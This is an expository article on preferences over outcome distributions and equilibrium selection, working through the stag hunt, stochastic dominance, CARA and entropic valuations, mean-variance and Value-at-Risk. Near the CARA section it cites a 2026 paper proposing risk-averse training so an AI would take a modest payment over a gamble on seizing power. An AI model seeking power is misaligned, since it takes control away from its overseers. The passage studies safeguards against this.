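# Preferences over Whole Distributions of Outcomes and Equilibrium Selection in Games

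## Lotteries, games and the problem of several equilibria

An agent acting under uncertainty chooses among distributions of outcomes, which specify what might happen and how probable each possibility is. Many people would prefer a sure 50 dollars to a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing, although both average 50 dollars. Decision theory studies such preferences and whether they are rational. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents do. Many games have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player would want to be the only one to change. Economists call the problem of predicting or recommending one of them equilibrium selection. A player who is unsure what the others will do faces a distribution of outcomes for each action, so preferences over distributions can affect which action the player chooses and therefore which equilibrium the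 players reach.

### Lotteries and how to value them

A lottery is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities. The coin toss is a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Its mean, or expected value, is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 dollars. The mean is an example of a valuation, a rule that assigns each lottery a single number so that an agent can rank them.

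Expected utility is another way to value a lottery. A utility function u assigns a number to each payoff, and expected utility averages those numbers instead of the payoffs. With u(x) = √x, 100 dollars has utility 10 and nothing has utility 0, so a coin toss between the two has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. Here it is 25 dollars, because √25 = 5. This agent would sell the coin toss for any price above 25 dollars, although its mean is 50 dollars.

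The Kellogg School of Management's lecture notes *Module 1* define attitudes to risk by that gap. For every lottery that involves real uncertainty, a risk-averse agent has a certainty equivalent below the mean, a risk-neutral agent has one equal to the mean, and a risk-seeking agent has one above it. An agent with u(x) = x², for example, is risk-seeking and would value the coin toss at about 71 dollars. Under expected utility, risk aversion comes from a concave utility function, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Course slides from Columbia University illustrate this with a pauper who has an even chance of 1,000,000 dollars or nothing and is offered 499,999 dollars instead. If 0, 499,999 and 1,000,000 dollars have utilities 0, 10 and 16, the gamble has an expected utility of 8 and the offer a utility of 10, so the pauper accepts the offer even though it is a dollar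 less than the mean.

Averaging utilities requires more than a ranking of outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, if an agent prefers a to b and b to c, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking no better than 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 do, so averages of such numbers are meaningless. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, built a usable scale from choices among lotteries. In its simplest form, the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The agent in the coin toss is indifferent between 25 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, so 25 dollars has utility 0.5. The method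 assumes that the agent's choices are consistent. For instance, the agent must not care whether a lottery runs in one stage or two if the final probabilities are the same.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

In the simplest kind of game, the players choose their actions simultaneously and independently, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) gives the standard definitions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. It can describe a player who deliberately randomises, or what someone else believes about a player who does not. Expected utility accommodates both, since its probabilities may be objective chances or degrees of belief (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). A player's uncertain belief about an opponent therefore turns an action into a lottery,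 just as a coin toss would.

A best reply is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if mixed strategies are allowed. Some games, such as matching pennies, have none without them. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ, so whichever faces they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side.

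Van Damme argues for equilibrium on the grounds that any other recommendation would defeat itself, because a player who believed that the others would follow it would have a reason to depart from it. This argument assumes that there is a single recommendation, but it doesn't settle which one to make when a game has several equilibria. Sometimes this seems not to matter. In Hi-lo, a game discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players get 10 each if both take their first action, 1 each if both take their second, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, but hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the first.

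### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is harder. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) turn a passage from Rousseau's discourse on inequality into a formal game. Each hunter decides alone whether to join the others in hunting a stag, which succeeds only with enough help, or to hunt hares. Here is a two-player version, with the player's own payoff in each cell and the same payoffs for the other player.

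| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 3 |

If the other player hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 2, so stag is the best reply. If the other player hunts hare, hunting hare yields 3 and hunting stag yields nothing, so hare is the best reply. Both hunting stag is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms contrasts this game with the prisoner's dilemma, where individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit. The two need not conflict in the stag hunt, where what is rational for one hunter depends on what that hunter believes about the other.

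Refinements, the extra conditions game theorists have proposed to rule out implausible equilibria, don't help to choose between the matched outcomes. Each is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone does strictly worse, and van Damme and Carlsson note that strict equilibria survive all the established refinements. Choosing between them therefore requires a different kind of criterion.

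### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and maximin

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibria do. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare, so payoff dominance selects stag.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Against that opponent, stag averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and hare averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's original definition, which also covers asymmetric games, multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Each player loses 4 − 2 = 2 by leaving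 the stag equilibrium and 3 − 0 = 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 4 for stag and 9 for hare, and hare is again risk-dominant.

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, call an equilibrium maximin if each player's action has the highest worst-case payoff. The worst payoff is 0 for stag and 2 for hare, so maximin also selects hare. The rule has a firm rationale in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and it makes sense to prepare for the most damaging reply. In the stag hunt, a player gains nothing from leaving the other empty-handed, so caution is the only reason to use maximin. The rule also ignores probabilities, so a player who is 99 percent sure of the other's help would still hunt hare.

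Risk dominance and maximin agree here, but they respond to different features of a game. Suppose both actions paid 3 more whenever the other player hunted hare. Stag would then pay 4 if the other player hunted stag and 3 if the other hunted hare, while hare would pay 2 or 6. The bonus does not depend on the player's own action, so no best reply changes and hare remains risk-dominant. But payoff dominance switches to hare, because the hare equilibrium now pays 6 and the stag equilibrium 4. Maximin switches to stag, whose lowest payoff is now 3, compared with 2 for hare. Harsanyi and Selten made insensitivity to such changes an axiom of risk dominance, called best-reply invariance. Together with three milder axioms, it characterises risk dominance for two-player games with two actions and two strict equilibria.

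In the original game the two Harsanyi–Selten criteria conflict, and Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they held that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme finds the arguments "not fully convincing". He and Carlsson had earlier illustrated the doubt with a bet in which you win 10,000 dollars if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose 90,000 if the stranger declines. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to accept, but a risk-neutral person should accept only if at least 90 percent sure that the stranger will. Harsanyi himself later took a different approach in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), which measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable. Neumann and Vogt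 (2009), in *Do Players’ Beliefs or Risk Attitudes Determine The Equilibrium Selections*, count this among the theories that give more weight to risk dominance than to payoff dominance.

The players here choose without communicating. Talking beforehand might help them settle on stag, though van Damme cites an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that it cannot create trust where none exists. That argument depends on the payoffs. In van Damme's version of the game, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and only 2 otherwise, so even a player who means to hunt hare gains by promising stag, and the promise carries no information. In the game above, a hare hunter does better when the other player hunts hare too, which would make a promise of stag more believable.

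### The belief that makes the means equal

Let p be the probability that a player assigns to the other hunting stag. The mean payoff is 4p from stag and 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p from hare. A risk-neutral player compares only these means, which are equal at p = 0.6. This is the threshold belief, above which the player hunts stag and below which the player hunts hare. Mohammadi and colleagues give the general formula, which amounts to the loss from leaving the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of the losses from leaving each equilibrium, here 3/(2 + 3).

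The threshold of 0.6 also gives the game a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If each player hunts stag with probability 0.6, neither can gain by changing strategy, but both average 2.4, which is less than they get in either matched outcome. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) defines the size of stag's basin of attraction as the highest probability of the other player hunting hare at which stag is still a best reply. Here that is 0.4, one minus the threshold, and stag would be risk-dominant only if it exceeded one half.

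At the threshold belief, the player's two actions are these lotteries:

| Action | If the other hunts stag (probability 0.6) | If the other hunts hare (probability 0.4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Hare | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

The two actions have equal means, so a player who cares only about the mean has no reason to choose one over the other. Any preference between them must come from the player's attitude to the rest of the distribution, either to stag's 40 percent chance of paying nothing or to its chance of paying 4, which hare never pays. At this belief, choosing an equilibrium is the same problem as choosing between lotteries with equal means.

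### Payoffs in money and payoffs in utility

This depends on what the numbers in the table measure, which people often confuse. Suppose first that they are amounts of money and that the player's utility function is u(x) = √x. The utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 0 are then 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 0. At a belief of 0.6, stag has expected utility 1.2 and hare about 1.54, so the player hunts hare even though the two choices have the same expected amount of money. The threshold belief therefore rises above 0.6.

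Now suppose that 4, 3, 2 and 0 are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These numbers already include the player's dislike of risk, so at a belief of 0.6 the player is indifferent, however risk-averse. Taking square roots again would count the same aversion twice. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes the utility reading as the traditional one in game theory. He also defends the accompanying rule that the analyst must put everything that motivates the players into the payoffs when modelling the game, and may not add new motives while solving it. Experiments, however, pay in money, as does the stag hunt used as the running example here, and money payoffs include no attitude to risk until someone adds it.

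Neumann and Vogt's experiment used lotteries to measure each person's attitude to risk separately from their guesses about a partner, which a game alone could not do. In the game, one action paid 200 or 0 euro cents and the other paid 120 or 150, depending on the partner. The same people also chose between lotteries in nine pairs with exactly these payoffs and stated probabilities, with the chance of the 200 ranging from 90 percent down to 10 percent. A risk-neutral person would switch to the safer lottery when the chance of the 200 fell from 70 to 60 percent.

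The "risk" in "risk dominance" is uncertainty about what the other player will do. Neumann and Vogt stress that the concept does not measure risk preferences, though its name can suggest that it does. Harsanyi and Selten's reasoning about this uncertainty, which van Damme sets out, works for players who simply maximise their average payoff. Each hunter starts out thinking that the other has already settled on stag or on hare, and assigns some probability z to stag. A hunter with z above 0.6 will hunt stag. The other hunter does not know z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so expects the first to hunt stag with probability 0.4. This is below 0.6, so both hunt hare.

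## Comparing two lotteries with the same mean by stochastic dominance

When two actions have the same mean, a player's choice between them depends on their attitude to risk, which an analyst rarely knows exactly. The analyst can still predict the choice if all players in some broad class, such as everyone who prefers more money to less or everyone who is risk-averse, would choose the same action. Stochastic dominance is the standard test for such agreement.

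### First-order and second-order dominance

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries by their cumulative distributions, which give the probability of receiving x or less for each amount x. One lottery first-order dominates another if this probability is never higher and is lower for at least one amount. Everyone who prefers more money to less prefers the dominant lottery. For example, hunting stag pays either 4 or nothing. Hunting stag at a belief of 0.7 first-order dominates hunting stag at a belief of 0.6 because the chance of getting nothing is 0.3 rather than 0.4.

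First-order dominance can't rank two different lotteries with the same mean, because the dominant lottery always has the higher mean. Second-order dominance compares the areas under the cumulative distributions instead. One lottery second-order dominates another if the area under its cumulative distribution, from the lowest payoff up to x, is never larger than the other's for any x and is smaller for at least one. The figures below are for the stag hunt at a belief of 0.6.

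| Payoff x | Stag: probability of x or less | Hare: probability of x or less | Stag: area up to x | Hare: area up to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Stag has the higher cumulative probability in the first row and hare has the higher one in the next two, so neither lottery first-order dominates the other. But the area under hare's cumulative distribution up to any payoff is never larger than the area under stag's, so hare second-order dominates stag.

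The area up to x is also the average amount by which the lottery falls short of a target of x. With a target of 3, stag falls short by 3 with probability 0.4, for an average shortfall of 1.2. Hare falls short by 1 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.6. Hare's average shortfall is no greater than stag's at any target, so every risk-averse player with this belief prefers to hunt hare, and every risk-seeking player with the same belief prefers to hunt stag.

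### Spreads, noise and rejection by the risk-averse

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, considered three natural definitions of when one random quantity is more variable than another. They proved that, for payoffs within a bounded range, all three are equivalent to the area test with equal means.

By one definition, a lottery is riskier than another if it can be produced from the other by mean-preserving spreads, which move probability outward from the centre without changing the mean. Two such spreads turn hare into stag. Hare pays 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 2.4. The first spread moves 0.2 of the probability from 2 down to 0, and 0.4 from 3 up to 4. The mean loses 0.2 × 2 and gains 0.4 × 1, so it stays at 2.4. The second spread divides the 0.4 that remains at 2 equally between 0 and 4. The result is stag, which pays 4 with probability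 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

The riskier lottery also equals the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever the safer lottery's outcome. Suppose that a hunter who receives 2 from hunting hare must stake it on a fair coin toss for 4 or nothing, and that a hunter who receives 3 must stake it on a 75 percent chance of 4. Neither gamble changes the average, and the hunter ends up with 4 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, as in the stag lottery.

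A lottery is also riskier than another with the same mean if every agent with a concave utility function weakly prefers the other. Adding mean-zero noise to a lottery makes it riskier in this sense. The noise cannot raise expected utility, because the average of a concave function over a gamble is at most its value at the gamble's mean. The proof of the converse uses utility functions that penalise only the shortfall from a target. These functions are concave, so if every risk-averse agent weakly prefers the other lottery, the riskier one must have at least as large an average shortfall from every target. This is the area condition, and Rothschild and Stiglitz show how to construct the mean-preserving spreads from it.

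Even when people agree about which lottery is better, the most risk-averse may not choose it most often. Economists usually treat choices as noisy and assume that the chance of choosing a lottery depends on the difference in expected utility between it and the alternative. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that with the most common utility functions, such models predict that the more risk-averse of two people will sometimes choose the riskier lottery more often. In their example, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and her choices are less noisy. Offered 10 dollars for sure or an even chance of 4 or 16, Anne takes the sure amount 65 percent of the time and Bob 62 percent. When the amounts triple, the predicted rates are 69 percent for Anne and 74 percent for Bob, because the utility difference grows more slowly for her than for him. Both still choose the sure amount,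 which is the dominant option, more than half the time.

### Why a lower variance is not enough

The variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean, is 3.84 for stag and 0.24 for hare. A mean-preserving spread always increases the variance, so when one lottery dominates another with the same mean, it also has the lower variance. But a lottery can have a lower variance than another with the same mean without dominating it.

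*An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences* (Ebert and Wiesen, 2009) uses a pair of lotteries that helps show this. One loses 80 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The other loses 40 with probability 3/4 and gains 40 otherwise. The table adds 80 to every payoff, so none is negative, and includes a stretched version of the second lottery.

| Lottery | Probability 3/4 | Probability 1/4 | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
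|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss | 80 | 0 | 60 | 1,200 | −1.15 |
| Rare gain | 40 | 120 | 60 | 1,200 | +1.15 |
| Stretched rare gain | 36 | 132 | 60 | 1,728 | +1.15 |

The rare loss has a lower variance than the stretched rare gain, but risk-averse people disagree about which is better. Someone with utility u(x) = √x has an expected utility of 6.71 from the rare loss and 7.37 from the stretched rare gain, so they choose the lottery with the higher variance. Someone who has no use for more than 80 is also risk-averse, but values the rare loss at 60 and the stretched rare gain at 47.

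The difference in the skewness column explains the disagreement. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is negative when the long tail is on the low side. The rare loss has a 1/4 chance of ending 60 below its mean, and the rare gain has a 1/4 chance of ending 60 above. Squaring the deviations removes their sign, so both lotteries have the same variance. The square-root function is steepest near zero, so it penalises the rare loss heavily, but a person with no use for more than 80 gets little from a rare gain. In terms of areas, the rare loss has the larger average shortfall from a target of 36 (9 against 0) but the smaller from a target of 80 (20 against 33), so neither lottery dominates.

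Rothschild and Stiglitz prove the general result that whenever two lotteries have equal means and neither dominates, some risk-averse person prefers the first and another prefers the second. Ranking lotteries with equal means by variance always matches ranking them by expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic. For other risk-averse utility functions, variance is still reliable for comparing a lottery with a stretched copy of itself around the same mean, such as the two rare gains in the table.

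Which tail a person prefers depends on prudence, an attitude separate from risk aversion. Suppose a person has an even chance of losing a fixed sum or losing nothing, and must add a gamble with a mean of zero to one of the two results. A prudent person adds it to the result without the loss. In Ebert and Wiesen's experiment, 65 percent of choices were prudent, and 34 of the 72 participants chose prudently often enough to count as prudent. The prudent option in these choices always has the higher skewness, but Ebert and Wiesen found that prudence did not coincide with a taste for skewness in simple two-outcome lotteries.

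### From lotteries to actions

The stag and hare lotteries depend on the player's belief about the other hunter, which an analyst may not know. In *Safety, in Numbers*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2023) therefore compare actions across all beliefs. One action is safer than another if, at every belief where a player prefers it, the player would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. Becoming more risk-averse means replacing the utility function u with φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave.

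Pease and Whitmeyer prove that this definition is equivalent to a condition on payoffs alone. Take any state of the world in which action a is better and any state in which action b is better. Then a is safer than b exactly when, for every such pair of states:

- b pays at least as much in the state that favours b as a pays in the state that favours a;
- a pays at least as much in the state that favours b as b pays in the state that favours a.

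Let a be hunting hare, which is better if the other player hunts hare (a payoff of 3 instead of 0), and let b be hunting stag, which is better if the other player hunts stag (4 instead of 2). Both conditions hold, since 4 ≥ 3 and 2 ≥ 0, so hare is safer than stag.

Another equivalent condition is single crossing, in which the safer action's cumulative distribution starts below the other's and crosses it once. In the stag hunt, this happens at every belief that gives positive probability to both of the other player's actions. Earlier economists had shown that single crossing is sufficient for a more risk-averse agent to keep preferring the safer option, and Pease and Whitmeyer add that it is also necessary.

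With two states, the proof only has to show which way the threshold belief moves. Start from a risk-neutral player and let φ be the utility function of a risk-averse one. The threshold is again the loss from leaving the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of the two losses, now measured in utility:

[φ(3) − φ(0)] / ([φ(3) − φ(0)] + [φ(4) − φ(2)])

This is at least the risk-neutral threshold of 0.6 whenever

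[φ(3) − φ(0)]/3 ≥ [φ(4) − φ(2)]/2.

Each side is the average slope of φ over an interval. A concave function becomes flatter as payoffs rise, so its average slope from 0 to 3 is at least its average slope from 0 to 4, which is at least its average slope from 2 to 4. The inequality therefore holds for every concave φ. The two comparisons rely on 4 ≥ 3 and 2 ≥ 0, the conditions just checked. If either condition failed, some kinked concave function would move the threshold the other way.

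With φ(x) = √x, the threshold rises to about 0.75. A player with this utility function and a belief of 0.7 hunts hare, although stag averages 2.8 and hare 2.3.

### When neither action is safer

Adding the same bonus to both actions' payoffs when the other player hunts hare does not change a risk-neutral player's threshold, but it can change which action is safer.

| Bonus | Stag pays | Hare pays | Safer action | Threshold with √x |
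|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 0 | 2 or 3 | Hare | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4 or 1.5 | 2 or 4.5 | Neither | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4 or 3 | 2 or 6 | Stag | 0.55 |

Hare is safer for bonuses up to 1, and stag is safer for bonuses of 2 or more. In between, risk aversion alone does not determine whether the threshold rises or falls. With a bonus of 1.5, the threshold is about 0.64 for a player who counts any shortfall below 2 twice, and about 0.56 for a player who puts almost no value on the part of a payoff above 4. With this bonus and a belief of 0.6, both lotteries have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.5. They differ only in skewness, like the rare loss and the rare gain.

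An action can have a narrower gap between its payoffs than another action without being safer. With a bonus of 1.2, hare yields 2 or 4.2 and stag yields 4 or 1.2. Hare has the narrower gap, but it fails the first condition because its best payoff is higher than stag's. An action with the same payoff in every state is safer than any alternative that is better in some states and worse in others.

With more than two states, the conditions must hold for every pair of states that favour different actions. "Safer than" then need not be transitive, and Pease and Whitmeyer give an example with three actions.

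| Action | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Here a is safer than b, and b is safer than c, but a is not safer than c. Since a has the higher payoff in state 1 and c has the higher payoff in state 2, a would be safer than c only if its payoff in state 2 were at least as high as c's payoff in state 1. But a's payoff in state 2 is 2, and c's payoff in state 1 is 4. An agent who is sure that state 0 will not occur could therefore switch from a to c on becoming more risk-averse, because a's payoff of 2 is the lowest that either gives in states 1 and 2.

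In this example neither a nor c is safer than the other. Pease and Whitmeyer show that "safer than" ranks all the actions from safest to riskiest if two conditions hold. The first is that the states run from worst to best for every action. The second is that for any two actions, one is better in all the states below some point and the other is better in all the states above it.

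## Choosing how to score a whole distribution

At a belief of 0.6, hare second-order dominates stag, so every risk-averse player with that belief hunts hare. But dominance does not show how strong the preference is or what would reverse it. If a successful stag hunt paid 6 instead of 4, stag would have a mean of 3.6, against 2.4 for hare, but still a 40 percent chance of paying nothing. Neither lottery would dominate the other, so risk-averse players could disagree. Predicting a particular player's choice therefore requires a valuation. Different valuations respond to different features of a distribution, so they differ in how large a prize would make up for the risk of getting nothing.

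### Expected utility

With the square-root utility function used earlier, stag has an expected utility of 1.20 and hare 1.54. Squaring these gives certainty equivalents of 1.44 for stag and 2.38 for hare.

The main argument for expected utility is that it follows from simpler assumptions. Johnstone and Lindley (2013) point out in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* that the rule is a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms about preferences, such as that an agent can rank all lotteries and does so consistently. The theorem does not settle whether a rational agent must accept those axioms.

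The axioms do not determine the utility function, and choosing the square root makes risk aversion depend on wealth. Economists measure the strength of risk aversion at a wealth of w by absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), which is the rate at which the slope of the utility function falls, divided by the slope itself. For the square root it equals 1/(2w), so it shrinks as the agent gets richer. A player who already has 100, and who applies the square root to total wealth, values stag at 2.39 and hare at 2.40. The same utility function therefore gives a strong preference for hare or almost none, depending on the player's existing wealth, which the game's payoffs leave out.

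### Constant absolute risk aversion and the entropic measure

One family of utility functions avoids this dependence on wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α > 0.

The slope of this function is αe^(−αw) and its second derivative is −α²e^(−αw), so absolute risk aversion equals α at every level of wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The certainty equivalent c of a lottery X solves

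1 − e^(−αc) = 1 − E[e^(−αX)],

which gives

c = −(1/α) log E[e^(−αX)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average and log for the natural logarithm. Adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises c by exactly that sum, so wealth does not affect choices between lotteries.

Writing β for −α turns this formula into the entropic measure, (1/β) log E[e^(βX)], which Mohammadi and colleagues use to model players in coordination games. A negative β is risk-averse and a positive β is risk-seeking. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean. With β = −1, the two lotteries score as follows:

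- stag: −log(0.6e^(−4) + 0.4) = 0.89
- hare: −log(0.6e^(−2) + 0.4e^(−3)) = 2.29

With β = 1, stag scores 3.50 and hare 2.52, so a risk-seeking player with the same belief hunts stag.

An expansion shows which features of a lottery matter when β is small. Let μ be the mean, σ² the variance and κ the average cubed deviation from the mean. Then E[e^(βX)] is approximately e^(βμ)(1 + β²σ²/2 + β³κ/6). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

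μ + (β/2)σ² + (β²/6)κ,

plus smaller terms. Stag has a variance of 3.84 and an average cubed deviation of −3.07. With β = −0.1, the expansion gives 2.4 − 0.192 − 0.005 = 2.203, and the exact value is 2.204. With β = −1 it gives −0.03, which is less than the lottery's worst payoff, so the approximation is useful only near zero.

The variance term changes sign with β, but the skewness term does not, because it is multiplied by β². Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents of this kind therefore both prefer a long upper tail. With β = −0.01, the rare gain from the earlier comparison is worth 54.8 and the rare loss is worth 53.3, although they have the same mean and variance.

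Another attraction of the entropic measure is that it is additive, meaning that two independent lotteries together are worth the sum of their separate values. At β = −1, two independent stag hunts are worth 1.78, twice the value of one. An agent with square-root utility values one hunt at 1.44 but two at 3.91. This agent would trade each hunt for a sure 1.5 when considering them one at a time, but would refuse to trade the pair for a sure 3.

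Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, show that few valuations avoid this. They consider valuations of bounded lotteries that depend only on the distribution and value a sure amount at itself. If such a valuation is additive and never scores a first-order dominant lottery lower, it must be an entropic measure or a weighted average of entropic measures with different values of β. This family includes the mean, as well as the worst and best payoffs, which the entropic measure approaches as β goes to minus and plus infinity respectively. If an organisation lets its members choose separately among independent gambles, their combined choices can avoid every dominated result only if they all use the same valuation from this family.

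The main drawback is sensitivity to scale. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises the value of stag at β = −1 only from 0.89 to 0.92. Stag can never be worth more than −log 0.4 = 0.92 at this β, however large the payoff from a successful hunt, because CARA utility never exceeds 1. A β that gives sensible results for small stakes can therefore give extreme results for large ones.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends CARA as a target for training AI systems, treats this ceiling as an advantage. With α = 0.01 and payoffs in dollars, an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 percent chance of any sum, however large. Such an AI could prefer a modest payment to a gamble on seizing power. The paper concedes that these choices may seem silly and that CARA is a poor model of human preferences. With an α 10,000 times smaller, the AI is close to risk-neutral over stakes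 of about 1,000 dollars, but the 394 dollars in the example rises to about 3.94 million.

CARA utility has no matching lower bound for losses. With α = 0.01, an agent would refuse a gamble that was almost certain to pay an enormous sum if it carried a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 dollars. Lotteries with thick tails are also a problem because the average of e^(βX) can be infinite even when the mean and variance are finite.

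### Mean minus variance

A simpler valuation subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean:

V(X) = E[X] − λVar[X],

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, stag scores 2.4 − 3.84 = −1.44 and hare scores 2.4 − 0.24 = 2.16.

The economist Harry Markowitz introduced mean-variance methods for choosing investments in the 1950s, and Johnstone and Lindley describe them as by far the most recognised framework in business decision-making. An investor needs only the mean and variance of each portfolio's returns. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives the method from three simple axioms, one of which is that a mean-preserving spread never raises a lottery's value. For normally distributed payoffs, the method coincides with the entropic measure if λ = −β/2.

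But this valuation has a serious flaw. It scores stag at −1.44 and a sure payoff of 0 at 0, even though stag yields either 4 or 0 and so first-order dominates the sure 0. An agent who used this valuation would choose the sure 0 over stag, and would even accept a sure loss of up to 1.44 to avoid stag.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, discuss a standard example of the same flaw:

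| Lottery | Four equally likely payoffs | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| g | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.75 | 2.19 | 0.56 |

Lottery g pays at least as much as f in every case, but f has the higher score. This can happen because raising a payoff can increase the variance enough to lower the score. If a payoff x with probability p rises by a small amount ε, the mean μ rises by pε and the variance changes by about 2p(x − μ)ε. The score therefore falls whenever x is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 1, this limit is 0.5. Even hare's better payoff of 3 is over the limit, at 0.6 above its mean, so raising it to 3.1 lowers hare's score from 2.16 to 2.15.

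One fix, known as monotone mean-variance, caps payoffs that are too far above the mean before computing the score. In the example, it caps both lotteries at 2.5, leaving each with payoffs of 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, so the agent is now indifferent between f and g instead of preferring f. Wang and colleagues propose also putting a positive lower limit on how much an extra unit of payoff counts in each state. This makes g score strictly higher, but someone has to choose the limits.

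The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch turned the flaw into a general objection in 1969. In an illustration by Johnstone and Lindley, ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, for a mean of 10 and a variance of 225. Ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal probability, for a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. With λ = 0.025 both tickets score 4.375, although B is plainly better. Borch concluded that nobody can rationally be indifferent between two different combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong, because the example shows only that an agent cannot be indifferent between every pair of lotteries with those means and variances.

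Quadratic utility, u(x) = 2ax − x², is a common defence of judging lotteries by mean and variance, because its expected value, 2aμ − μ² − σ², depends only on those two quantities. But this utility function peaks at x = a, and beyond that point more money makes the agent worse off. If a = 35, for example, payoffs of 25 and 45 have the same utility, so the agent is indifferent between tickets A and B. The defence therefore works only if all payoffs lie below a. Mean-variance methods are safer when payoffs are normally distributed, since one normal distribution can first-order dominate another only if their variances are equal.

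### Value-at-Risk and the tail average

Variance counts payoffs far above the mean as risk, even though few people would object to them. Banks and insurers often look only at bad outcomes. The Value-at-Risk of a lottery at, say, 10 percent is the payoff 10 percent of the way along its outcomes when they are ordered from worst to best. Finance usually reports it as a loss, with the sign reversed, but this report keeps it as a payoff so that higher is better. At 10 percent, stag scores 0 and hare scores 2.

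At 45 percent, however, stag scores 4 and hare still scores 2. The 40 percent chance of getting nothing no longer affects stag's score because it lies entirely below the cut-off. The score would still be 4 if a failed hunt gave the player −1,000. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that Value-at-Risk gives the smallest loss within the worst share of outcomes and does not depend on how much larger the other losses in that share are.

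They recommend instead the average over that share, called the tail average, expected shortfall or conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR). With a large sample of outcomes, one would sort them and average the lowest 40 percent. The worst 40 percent of outcomes are all zeros for stag and all twos for hare, so the tail average is 0 for stag and 2 for hare.

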